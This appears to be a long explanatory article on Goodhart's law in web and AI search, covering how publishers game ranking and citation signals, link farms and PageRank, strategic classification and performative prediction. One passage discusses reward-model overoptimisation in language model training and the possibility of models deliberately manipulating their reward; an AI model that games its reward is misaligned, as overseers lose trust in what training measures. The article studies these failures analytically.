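# Goodhart's law in AI search: what happens when web content is written to be ranked and cited by language models

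## What is Goodhart's law, and how do AI systems choose their sources?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. It comes from monetary economics, and writers have since applied it to exam results, hospital stays and scientists' citation counts. It also applies to web search, because a search system cannot observe a page's quality directly and has to infer it from things the page's owner can change. This is true both of search engines that return a list of links and of AI search systems, in which a language model searches the web and writes an answer, usually with citations. Examples of AI search systems include ChatGPT's web search and Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran 24,000 queries in 243 countries and found that AI Overviews had spread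 from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025.

### A remark about money

In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each country chose the monetary aggregate (a way of counting the money in an economy) that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the central banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". In a later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It is therefore a rule of thumb that may not hold in every case or to the same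 degree.

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an example. Sales of wedding rings in April predict the number of weddings in June and, less reliably, the number of births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to reduce births, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and ring sales would no longer predict births.

The wording most people know came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper about the audit of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, notes that Strathern had examination performance in mind. Keith Hoskin had expressed the idea in nearly the same words in 1996.

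Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s from evaluating social programmes. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. One of Campbell's cases was an experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores no longer measured what the children knew, and the teaching got worse.

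The Texarkana case supplies the vocabulary for the rest of the subject. What the schools cared about was learning, which nobody can measure directly. The test score was a *proxy*, something measurable used in place of what one cares about. It became a *target* when the contractors' pay came to depend on it. In web search the proxies are *ranking signals*: properties of a page, or of the links to it, that a system uses to decide how prominently to show it. Visibility is the pay. (There is more than one way for a proxy to fail under this kind of pressure, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort them into types.)

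### Why search runs on proxies

Google's index holds hundreds of billions of pages, too many for anyone to check for truth, and a search has to return useful results in a fraction of a second. Google's *How results are automatically generated* lists some of the signals its systems use instead: whether the words of the query appear on the page, whether other prominent websites link to it, how past users interacted with the results, and how quickly the page loads. Links are the best known of these signals, and Google says that PageRank, the link-based system it started with, is still part of its core ranking. *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, an account of a Google executive's testimony in the US government's antitrust case, puts the total number of signals at "maybe over a hundred".

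When its most advanced language system was BERT, an early language model, Google conceded that it often could not tell from a page's words or images whether something was exaggerated or incorrect. Danny Sullivan, the company's search liaison, said in September 2019 that its systems cannot verify accuracy and rely on signals of relevance and authority, as Search Engine Land's *Content accuracy is not a ranking factor* reports. A Google employee had been blunter in December 2016, writing in slides for colleagues, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." The slides, which Google (2023) disclosed in the antitrust case, describe a system that recorded how people reacted to a document and treated it as good if they liked it.

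As a check on its rankings, Google employs more than 10,000 people to rate the results of sample searches against written guidelines. It uses their ratings to judge whether its mixture of signals is producing good results overall, but the ratings do not set the rank of any page.

These admissions are old, and language models have changed a great deal since. A current model can explain a page about lawn care, summarise it or argue with it. But having a large model read the whole web for every question would be far too slow and expensive, so cheaper steps still pick out the few pages it reads. Even when a model reads a page closely, a sentence stating that a weedkiller is harmless to dogs looks the same whether or not anybody tested it on dogs. A model that judges the page by its text is therefore still using a proxy, though a more sophisticated one than a count of keywords.

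### One question, step by step

In May, Google (2026) announced a guide to its generative search features for website owners. The guide includes the question of how to fix a lawn full of weeds. Suppose a garden centre has published a page on this subject and wants an AI system to cite it.

The system first decides *whether to search* at all. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and that users can also start a search themselves. A question about weeds probably doesn't need current information, so the model may well answer from what it learned in training, and then the garden centre won't be cited, however good its page. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, cites an audit in which Schulte and colleagues put questions to ChatGPT repeatedly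 and found that 57.8% of the runs involved no web search. For Google, the share of queries that get an AI Overview varies with the sample. Xu and colleagues followed 55,393 trending queries over 40 days and saw an AI Overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Grossman and colleagues saw one for 51.5% of the queries in a sample meant to be representative.

If the system does search, it next fetches candidate pages, a step called *retrieval*. It often searches with queries it has written itself instead of the user's own words. Google's model generates several related queries at once, a technique that Google calls query fan-out. For the weedy lawn, they might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". ChatGPT typically rewrites the question too, sends the new version to outside search providers, and may send a more specific query after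 seeing the results. If the memory feature is on, it can also add personal details. For example, when a user in San Francisco who once mentioned being vegan asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco. The garden centre's page therefore has to match queries that no human typed. To be eligible at all, the page must be in Google's index, and for ChatGPT the site must let OpenAI's crawler in.

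Retrieval fetches many pages, so a second step, *reranking*, reorders them and selects the ones the model reads. Conventional search also works in stages. According to Nayak, Google uses one set of signals to cut the matching pages down to several hundred, then ranks those in a later phase that includes machine learning. An AI system has to cut much further because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Some systems also score individual passages, so one good paragraph on clover may count for more than the page around it. The exact weighting each product uses is a trade secret. OpenAI refers only to "multiple factors" intended to help users find relevant and reliable information.

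The selected passages go into the model's context, the text available to it while it writes an answer. The answer may combine information from several pages with things the model learned in training. Answering from documents fetched for the purpose is called retrieval-augmented generation.

The last step is *citing*. Developers use Anthropic's *Web search tool* to give the Claude models access to the web. Its citations are always on, and each includes the page's address and the cited text. But a citation is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Martinez points out that a model can cite a page without using it, and can paraphrase a page without linking to it. The garden centre's advice on mowing height might shape the whole answer while the link goes to another site. OpenAI warns users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and advises them to open the source.

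Google tells website owners that its generative features are rooted in its core ranking systems. But in another audit that Martinez reviews, Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the top ten ordinary results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top hundred. Google's statement can still be true. Fan-out probably explains part of the gap, because a page that doesn't rank for the user's question may rank well for one of the queries the model generated.

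### The chance of a citation

The outcome also varies from one occasion to the next. Kirsten and colleagues compared results two months apart and found that only 18% of the pages behind AI Overviews overlapped, against 45% for ordinary Google results. It makes little sense, then, to ask whether an AI system cites a page. One can ask how likely it is to do so, and Martinez writes the answer as a product of three probabilities:

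P(page cited) = P(search activated) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(page cited, given that the system retrieved it)

This follows from probability theory as long as a page can be cited only after a search has fetched it. It requires no other assumption about how any particular model works. The last term covers reranking, reading and writing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask about their weedy lawns. The system runs a search for 60% of them, or 600. It retrieves the garden centre's page in 5% of those searches, or 30, and cites the page in half of those, or 15. The overall chance of a citation is 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5%. If the garden centre rewrites its page so well that the model cites it every time it is retrieved, the chance doubles to 3%. The rewrite makes no difference for the other 970 people, because the system never retrieves the page for them.

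An experiment that gives a model five pages and measures which ones it cites sets the first two terms to one, so its percentages apply only to the last term. Sellers of visibility tools can make the same mistake. If their dashboard leaves out all the answers without citations, it will show a client a much larger share than the client really has.

### What publishers are competing for

Traditional search lists competing pages with their titles and addresses and leaves the choice to the reader, who can skip one that looks like an advertisement or open three and compare them. If somebody has tricked the ranking system, the reader has a chance to notice. In an AI answer, the model has already made the comparison. The reader can check the pages it cited but can't see which ones it left out, or why. There may also be less to compare. Aral and colleagues found that AI search showed significantly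 fewer sources from the long tail of small, seldom-visited sites than traditional search did, and that its responses were less varied.

*Search engine optimisation* (SEO) is the practice of changing pages, or the links to them, so that they rank higher in a search engine's list of links. *Generative engine optimisation* (GEO) is the newer practice of changing or placing content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. The name comes from a paper by Aggarwal and colleagues that first appeared in November 2023; some practitioners say "answer engine optimisation" instead. Neither term implies dishonesty. A garden centre that adds results from its own weedkiller trials is doing GEO whether the results are real or made up. Google says that its AI features require only good SEO and that many of the special tricks on sale do not work. It has an interest in discouraging those tricks, but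 it also knows its own systems.

The most direct benefit to the garden centre is a link that some readers will follow, perhaps to buy something. Google suggests that people who arrive this way may be more inclined to engage with a site, though its guide offers no figures. Even if nobody clicks, the business can benefit from being recommended by name or from having its own version of the facts in the answer. There is little hard evidence of these benefits. Watanabe and Nakayashiki, in a study that Martinez discusses, examined the logs of a website that had optimised some of its pages for AI answers. Total visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the untouched pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT itself grew. After adjusting for that growth, they estimated the effect of the optimisation at a factor of 1.82, but a more conservative test, which looked for similar jumps at other dates,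 gave a p-value of 0.16, too high to rule out chance.

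## Why does optimising for a signal weaken its link to quality?

To rank higher, the garden centre with the page on lawn weeds can test weedkillers on its own lawn and publish the results. This makes the page more useful and adds the kind of figures the ranking system may reward, so it counts as *improvement*, which raises both the signal and the quality. The garden centre can also make the figures up, which is *gaming* because it raises only the signal. Gaming is probably the main reason the link between signal and quality weakens, but the link can weaken even without it.

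### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who cares about a goal, can see only a metric, and keeps whatever scores high on that metric. In web search, the regulator is the search company, the goal is quality, and the metric is the ranking signal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that can break the link between the metric and the goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a system scores 500 pages about weeds and shows the top one. That page is probably good, but probably also lucky, perhaps because its wording happens to match the query. Choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as quality, so the winner tends to be worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. It says this form seems the easiest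 to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to mark down high scores in proportion to how noisy they are. Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid it. Both can be true, because marking every page down by the same proportion gives a more accurate estimate of each page's quality but leaves the same lucky page on top.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship holds over the ordinary range but fails outside it. A page that mentions clover ten times is more likely to be about clover than a page that mentions it once, but one that mentions it 500 times is probably a list of keywords. A search engine that has learned from ordinary pages that more mentions are better, and picks the page with the most, will pick the list. *Embedded Agency* notes that this is harder to anticipate than the regressional form, because behaviour changes sharply beyond the familiar range.

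*Causal* Goodhart occurs when somebody optimises a metric that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language model training, uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but making an answer longer does not make it better. Similarly, an editor who notices that the best gardening guides are long and tells writers to aim for 3,000 words gets padding, even though everybody involved is honest.

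In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different goals acts on the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of colonial India, where British authorities supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras to kill, a source the authorities had overlooked. A search company that counts links as recommendations has the same problem with link farms, which are networks of sites set up to link to other sites.

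*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category, and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection seems right for web search, because luck would affect rankings even if no publisher knew what the signals were. This effect of luck is better treated as a baseline that gaming then makes worse.

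### A model with numbers

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional case as a metric equal to the goal plus random noise. Adding a term for gaming gives

signal = quality + noise + gaming

We assume that the three terms are independent and measure each from its own average, so a page of average quality has quality 0. We start with the case where nobody games the signal, and we give quality a variance of 1 and noise a variance of 0.25. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean.

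The variances of independent terms add, so the signal has a variance of 1.25. Its correlation with quality is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If quality and noise also follow normal distributions (bell curves), a page's expected quality is its score divided by 1.25, so a page scoring 2 has an expected quality of 1.6.

Now suppose that some publishers game the signal a lot and others hardly at all, so that gaming has a variance of 4. The variance of the signal rises to 5.25. Its correlation with quality falls to 1/√5.25 = 0.44, and the expected quality of a page scoring 2 falls to 2/5.25 = 0.38.

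That last figure makes the damage look a bit worse than it is, because gaming has spread the scores out and a score of 2 now ranks lower. Before the gaming, a score of 2 put a page in roughly the top 4%. Now a page needs about 4.1 to rank that high, and a page with that score has an expected quality of 0.78. So a reader who picks a result from near the top gets about half the advantage over an average page that they would have got before.

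It is the *differences* in gaming that do this, not the amount. If every page adds exactly three points to its score, the order of the pages stays the same and the correlation goes back to 0.89. The publishers have simply wasted their effort. Yet none of them can afford to stop alone, because a page that gave up its three points would fall behind the rest. (If the gaming consists of false statements, readers lose as well, even though the ranking is no worse.)

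In practice publishers have different budgets, skills and scruples. Gaming may also depend on quality, because a publisher with nothing useful to say has more reason to game the signal. With the same variances, a correlation of −0.5 between quality and gaming reduces the correlation between signal and quality to zero, so ranking pages by the signal is no better than ranking them at random.

A publisher can also exploit the noise in the scores. Suppose it has a language model write 1,000 equally good versions of a page and keeps the one that scores highest. If the system's errors on the versions are independent, that version will score about 1.6 points above its quality on average, because picking the highest score picks the version with the largest error in its favour.

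The assumption of normal distributions matters most at the very top of the ranking. Under it, a higher score always means higher expected quality, however weak the link between them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The strong version is more likely when the gap has a long tail, meaning that extreme values are relatively common. A site that publishes a million machine-written pages overnight fits a long-tailed distribution better than a normal one, so the figures above may be too optimistic about the highest-scoring pages.

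### A judge that expects gaming

A company that knows publishers will react to its rule can design the rule with that reaction in mind. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) works out how this might be done, using school admissions as an example. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to choose its pupils. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who knew about the rule could buy many of them without reading any.

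"Strategic Classification" describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant sees the rule and may change some features, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so a change is worthwhile only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify Contestant correctly according to the *original* features.

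Suppose, with invented numbers, that the school wants children from homes that originally had at least 100 books, and that each extra book costs a family 0.05. A family will then buy up to 39 books to get in. If the school sets its bar at 100, it also admits every family that started with 61 or more. If it sets the bar at 139, families with 100 books buy another 39 and get in, while families with 99 would need 40, which isn't worth it. The higher bar selects exactly the right families, but it makes many of them buy books they don't want. Similarly, an AI search system that demanded more statistics than a good page needs would make honest publishers add unnecessary ones.

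The trick works because Contestant's cost of moving from one state to another is the difference between the values assigned to the two states. Hardt and colleagues call a broader class of such costs separable, and for these they found a fast algorithm that comes as close as one likes to the best possible rule. They tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of how hard it would be for spammers to change each feature of a message. The approach beat a standard classifier even when the estimate was quite inaccurate and there was only a little gaming.

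They proved that, for costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. This means that no fast method exists unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) showed that, under a similar assumption, it is also intractable in general to find a local optimum, a rule that no small adjustment would improve.

The main lesson for web search is that a signal's usefulness depends on how hard it is to fake. If faking it takes almost no effort, every page can meet any threshold the search company sets. A signal that was hard to fake when people had to write each page by hand may become easy to fake once a language model can write the pages.

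Search companies also protect their signals by keeping the weights secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is robust, since information can leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. A publisher can work it out by changing a page and watching where it ranks.

### Rules that reward improvement

*Strategic Classification* measures success against the features people started with, so a pupil who responds to the rule by reading the books gets no credit for it. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) objected that some of the effort people put into scoring well is desirable.

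In the numerical model, suppose that effort varies between pages with a variance of 4, as gaming did before, and that half of every point it adds to the signal is a real gain in quality. The correlation between signal and quality is then 0.93, compared with 0.89 when there is no effort. The correlation is 0.78 if a quarter of each point is real, and 0.44 if none of it is. Optimisation can therefore make a signal more informative if enough of the effort goes into improving the page itself.

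Whether optimising for a signal weakens its link to quality depends partly on the scoring rule. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a teacher who sees only a test score and a homework score. An hour of studying raises both by 2. An hour spent cheating on the test raises the test score by 3, and an hour spent copying homework answers raises the homework score by 3. A student graded on either score alone therefore gains more by cheating, but if the grade is the sum of the two scores, an hour of studying adds 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 3.

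But to match the gains from an hour of studying, the student needs 2/3 of an hour of cheating on the test and 2/3 of an hour of copying homework, or 4/3 hours in total. If scores rise in proportion to effort, studying is therefore the best use of the student's time whenever the test counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade. If only the test counts, cheating is best. If cheating and copying raised the scores by 5 an hour, matching both gains would take only 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 of an hour, and no choice of weights would make studying the best option.

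Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this holds generally. A rule can induce the kind of effort the judge wants if and only if people can't replace that effort with a smaller amount of some other effort while keeping every feature the judge sees at least as high. The proof assumes that a higher feature never counts against anyone. Whenever such a rule works, a weighted sum of the features works too.

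They apply the idea to a restaurant on a review site that uses both ratings and visitor numbers. The owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to turn up, but better food improves both measures. A search company could use the same reasoning to combine links, readers' reactions and the content of the page. Running real weedkiller trials may improve a page on all three at once, while someone gaming the ranking has to fake each of them separately.

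The argument fails if one easy action can fake every signal. If a single kind of cheating raised both scores in the classroom example by 3 an hour, the student could replace an hour of studying with 40 minutes of cheating, and no weighting would prevent it. Adding signals therefore helps more when they are hard to fake with the same action. It doesn't help much if they are all properties of the text, because one rewrite by a language model might raise the number of statistics, the clarity and the match with the query together.

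The theory also assumes that the judge knows how effort turns into features and that people respond optimally. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who only partly understand the rule, or who don't know which features cause which. Most publishers are closer to this position, and may adopt a useless trick or neglect an improvement that would have helped.

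### Rankings that change what they measure

After publishers respond to its rule, the search company retrains its models on new data, which the old model has helped to produce. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

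The same can happen with clicks, since the way past users interacted with results is one of Google's signals. Suppose that readers who saw two kinds of gardening guide equally prominently would click on the ones with photographs 70% of the time. A model learns this figure and moves those guides up the page. Suppose also that for every percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50%, the extra prominence adds 0.2 points to the click rate. The rate rises to 74%. The company retrains the model, which now predicts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. Prediction and click rate eventually meet at 75%. (The numbers are invented, but the mathematics is that of a biased coin in *Performative Prediction*.)

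A model at this point is *performatively stable*, meaning retraining it on the data it generates leaves it unchanged. It predicts clicks correctly but is still wrong about what readers would have chosen without its influence, an error that can't be detected from the click data alone.

The model with the smallest average error would predict 83%, which is too high, because the actual rate would be just under 77%. Its error would still be the smallest because it pushes readers into more one-sided behaviour, which is easier to predict. A company that minimised its error could end up steering its users when it only meant to understand them.

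Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data, and if the measure of error has a suitable shape (smooth and strongly convex). If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Strategic classification is a special case of their framework, but they don't need to know how much effort or money each change takes for each person. They instead rely on assumptions about how smoothly the data respond, as *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, explains.

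*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a fairly hopeful account of what happens when a model's influence is large. Suppose a video site predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the ones it expects to do well, so that actual watch time equals the video's quality plus three times the prediction. Each round of retraining then triples the influence of the previous prediction, and the predictions grow without limit. A penalty on large predictions can prevent this. With a penalty of 6 in Hardt's formula, each round keeps only 3/7 of the previous prediction, so the effect of the starting point fades and the predictions end up proportional to quality. They are too small, but they put the videos in the right order.

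This result needs two assumptions that may not hold for web search. The first is that promotion helps every video in the same proportion. If it helps some more than others, Hardt's own extension of the model shows that the predictions are no longer a uniform rescaling of quality, so the order can be wrong. The second is that the features keep the same relationship to quality. Once publishers start inventing test results, pages with test results are worse than they used to be, and a penalty on large predictions does not correct for that.

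### Should the most relevant page always come first?

Search engines are traditionally based on the *probability ranking principle*, which Robertson set out in 1977. Under this principle, a search engine lists documents in order of how likely they are to be relevant to the query. Under fairly mild conditions, no other order serves the user better. But this argument assumes that the documents don't change in response to how they are ranked.

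Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, show what can go wrong when authors respond. Suppose the garden centre's page covers both common weeds and a rare moss that no other site discusses. The garden centre mostly wants to attract people with weeds, and its page ranks low for them because half of it is about moss. So it deletes the moss. The page now ranks better for weeds, and anyone who searches for the moss finds nothing. Nobody has cheated, and the search engine put the most relevant page first every time. (A system that scores passages separately, as some AI systems do, may give the garden centre less reason to delete anything.)

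In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) proved that the principle can be suboptimal. They compared the best possible outcome for users with the worst equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a situation in which no publisher can gain by changing only its own pages. Ranking by relevance remains optimal if each page covers a single topic and every publisher writes equally well about all topics. It can be suboptimal if pages cover several topics, or if some publishers know more about one topic than another, which is surely the normal case.

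In some cases, adding a little randomness to the ranking helps. When two pages are about equally relevant, the search engine can sometimes put the lower-ranked one first if it covers more topics. This gives authors a reason to keep the extra topics on their pages, though the person searching today may see a slightly less relevant page first.

Ben Basat and colleagues assume that the search engine knows each page's true relevance, and much of their analysis covers only two publishers. Kurland and Tennenholtz list the use of imperfect estimates of relevance as an open problem. They also cite Raifer and colleagues, who found that content became less diverse in controlled ranking competitions between students. The students tended to copy the pages that had ranked highest before, because the rankings were their only evidence about the hidden ranking rule. If a winning page contains a false claim,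 copying may spread that claim too.

Competition between publishers may also have no equilibrium. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) models publishers who each have a preferred document and are penalised for departing from it. For example, two publishers might both prefer a document at point 0, while readers want one at point 1. Moving to point 1 lowers a publisher's payoff by 0.8, and a shorter move lowers it in proportion to the square of the distance. Ranking first raises the payoff by 1.

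If the closest document always wins, no pair of documents is stable. Either publisher can take first place by moving slightly towards the readers, and the other then moves slightly further. If both go all the way to 1, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5, but incurs a penalty of 0.8 for moving that far. One of them then does better by returning to 0. The other can now win with a less relevant document, so it moves back too, and the race starts again.

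The cause is that a tiny difference in relevance decides which publisher comes first. Madmon and colleagues propose a linear rule, under which a publisher's chance of coming first rises steadily with its relevance compared with its rivals' average. They proved that publishers who keep making changes that benefit themselves always settle under this rule. In the example, each moves about 38% of the way towards the readers and stays there, whatever the other does. With many publishers, however, the rule can reward relevance only slightly. Under a *softmax* rule, which strongly favours the most relevant document but gives the others some chance, publishers can cycle through the same changes indefinitely in specially chosen cases. In simulations with two publishers, they almost always settled, and with the right setting the rule served users better than strict ranking did.

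AI search may already be closer to these smoother rules than a list of links is, because an answer can cite several pages and the citations change from one run to the next. But nobody designed this variation to make outcomes stable, and a stable outcome isn't necessarily a good one. The model of Madmon and colleagues measures how close a document is to what readers are looking for, but has no term for whether the document is true.

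### Outsiders and a fixed judge

Goodhart's law also appears in the training of language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that, past a certain point, further optimisation can lower the answers' scores on a separate "gold" reward model, which stands in for actual human preferences.

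Web search closely resembles this, but the pressure comes from publishers. A developer runs the training and can stop when the answers begin to get worse, whereas a search company can't make publishers stop, because each of them gains by carrying on. It can change the judge, but publishers will then start to learn the new one.

Publishers also have their own goals, so the adversarial mechanism is present from the start. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left that mechanism out, on the grounds that the models of 2022 were not powerful enough to manipulate their reward deliberately, and warned that its findings might not hold once models were. So there is little reason to expect its curves to predict how fast web rankings get worse.

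*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between a model trained against its own reward and outsiders who change what a fixed judge reads. In its simulation of the second case, features associated with high rankings became a poorer guide to quality in all six subject areas.

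## What happened when links and page text became targets in web search?

Web search engines of the mid-1990s ranked pages largely by the words on them. In a search for "weedkiller", a page that used the word several times, or had it in the title, usually came ahead of a page that mentioned it once. This is a sensible way to rank text written without search engines in mind, but the owner of a page controls every word on it and can repeat a word with almost no effort.

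This led to *keyword stuffing*, filling a page with words people are likely to search for. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes a pornography site that adds thousands of keywords to its home page and colours the text so that visitors can't see it. Most of the words have nothing to do with pornography, so the site turns up for people looking for something else. Many search engines also gave extra weight to words in a site's address, so spammers created addresses that spelled out whole product searches, one for each model of camera case, all leading to the same computer. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2004) reported that web spam had recently increased dramatically and was making search results worse.

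### Links as recommendations

Google started in 1998 with a signal that a page's owner could not simply type in. Its PageRank algorithm scores a page by the links that point to it, and a link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself has a high score. The formula is

r(p) = (1 − c)/N + c × Σ r(q)/L(q)

where the sum runs over every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages on the web, and c is the damping factor, usually 0.85. One can picture a reader who follows a random link on the current page 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's score is the share of time this reader spends on it. If every page has at least one link, the scores add up to 1 and the average is 1/N.

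Links were a good proxy for quality while people made them for their own reasons. A teacher who listed gardening sites in 1997 gained nothing by including a bad one, and links were hard to fake because the bad site's owner couldn't add it to the teacher's page. Google's success changed this. A link could now bring in customers by raising a site's ranking, even if nobody clicked on it, so links became worth buying, swapping and planting.

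Larry Page, Sergey Brin and colleagues considered manipulation in the paper that introduced PageRank. Their boldest claim was that personalised versions, in which the random jumps go only to chosen pages such as a user's home page or bookmarks, were virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests. To score well, a page would need a link from an important page or links from many unimportant ones. At worst, they wrote, someone might buy links on important sites, but this seemed well under control because it costs money.

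### A farm of a hundred pages

The ordinary version of PageRank is certainly not immune. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out how a spammer can get the most from a link farm. In one of the best arrangements, k "boosting" pages link only to a target page, and the target links only back to them. Suppose that nobody else links to the farm. Let t be the target's score and b the score of each boosting page. The boosting pages share equally in what the target passes on, so

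b = (1 − c)/N + ct/k

The target receives everything that the boosting pages pass on:

t = (1 − c)/N + ckb

Putting the expression for b into the equation for t gives t(1 − c²) = (1 − c)(1 + ck)/N, and dividing both sides by 1 − c² gives

t = (1 + ck)/((1 + c)N)

With c = 0.85 and k = 100, this is 86/1.85 divided by N, so the target scores about 46 times the average page's score. Without the links back to the boosting pages, the target would score about 13 times the average.

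The farm's 101 pages hold a combined score of 101/N, exactly their proportional share, but nearly half of it sits on one page. PageRank is vulnerable because it gives every page a small starting score, and a spammer can make as many pages as the budget allows.

Two spammers can raise their target pages' scores further by cooperating. If each has a farm of 100 pages, they can remove the links from the targets to the boosting pages and link the two targets to each other. Both targets' scores then rise to 86 times the average. The added score comes from the boosting pages, whose own scores don't matter.

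Gyöngyi and colleagues computed PageRank for the 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003. The top 86 sites held 5% of the total score, or about 18,000 times the average each. The next 665 held another 5%, or about 2,300 times the average each. By the formula, a farm would need roughly 5,000 boosting sites to match a typical site in this second group. A farm of 100 pages, with a score of 46 times the average, could only win searches with weak competition. Yet almost 20% of the usable sites the researchers sampled from the second group were spam.

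A practitioner's response, Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques*, objected that good link spammers no longer linked their pages to one another but got links from as many pages as possible. But Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina said that spammers already widely used all the structures in their paper. Both may be right about different spammers. A group of pages that link only to one another is fairly easy to recognise, so a careful spammer would accept a lower score in exchange for a less suspicious pattern.

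The same equations can be used to check the claim about personalised PageRank. If the random jumps never land on the farm, its pages lose their starting score, so a farm with no links from outside scores zero however many pages it has. Page and Brin were right about this. But a spammer can get outside pages to link to the target by paying or tricking their owners. If the target and a single boosting page then link only to each other, the target scores 3.6 times what it would without that loop. The claim therefore depended on reputable sites not linking to spam, and spammers soon found ways to make them do so.

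### The fight over links

The words in a link were an early target. Google treated them as a description of the linked page, which they often are, since people who link to a page on clover tend to write "clover". In a *Google bomb*, many people link to the same page with the same misleading words. The best-known one began in 2003, when bloggers made George W. Bush's official biography the top result for "miserable failure". This was easy because nobody else was competing for the phrase. In January 2007, Google changed its algorithm so that such searches mostly returned articles about the prank. It kept using link text, which was too informative to give up, so people with less conspicuous purposes could still exploit it.

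Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed *TrustRank* in 2004 as an attempt to repair link-based ranking by considering where links come from. It uses the mathematics of personalised PageRank. An expert picks a small set of reputable sites, which receive all of the initial trust. Trust then flows along links, weakening at each step, and each site divides what it passes on equally among the sites it links to. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones.

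Spammers had even gamed the signal used to choose reputable sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues first looked for sites that led to many others, and found a lot of spam at the top of the list. Spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a volunteer-edited catalogue of websites, partly to look like useful hubs. The researchers threw out every site that wasn't in a major directory, inspected 1,250 of the rest and kept 178, each run by an identifiable organisation such as a university, company or government body.

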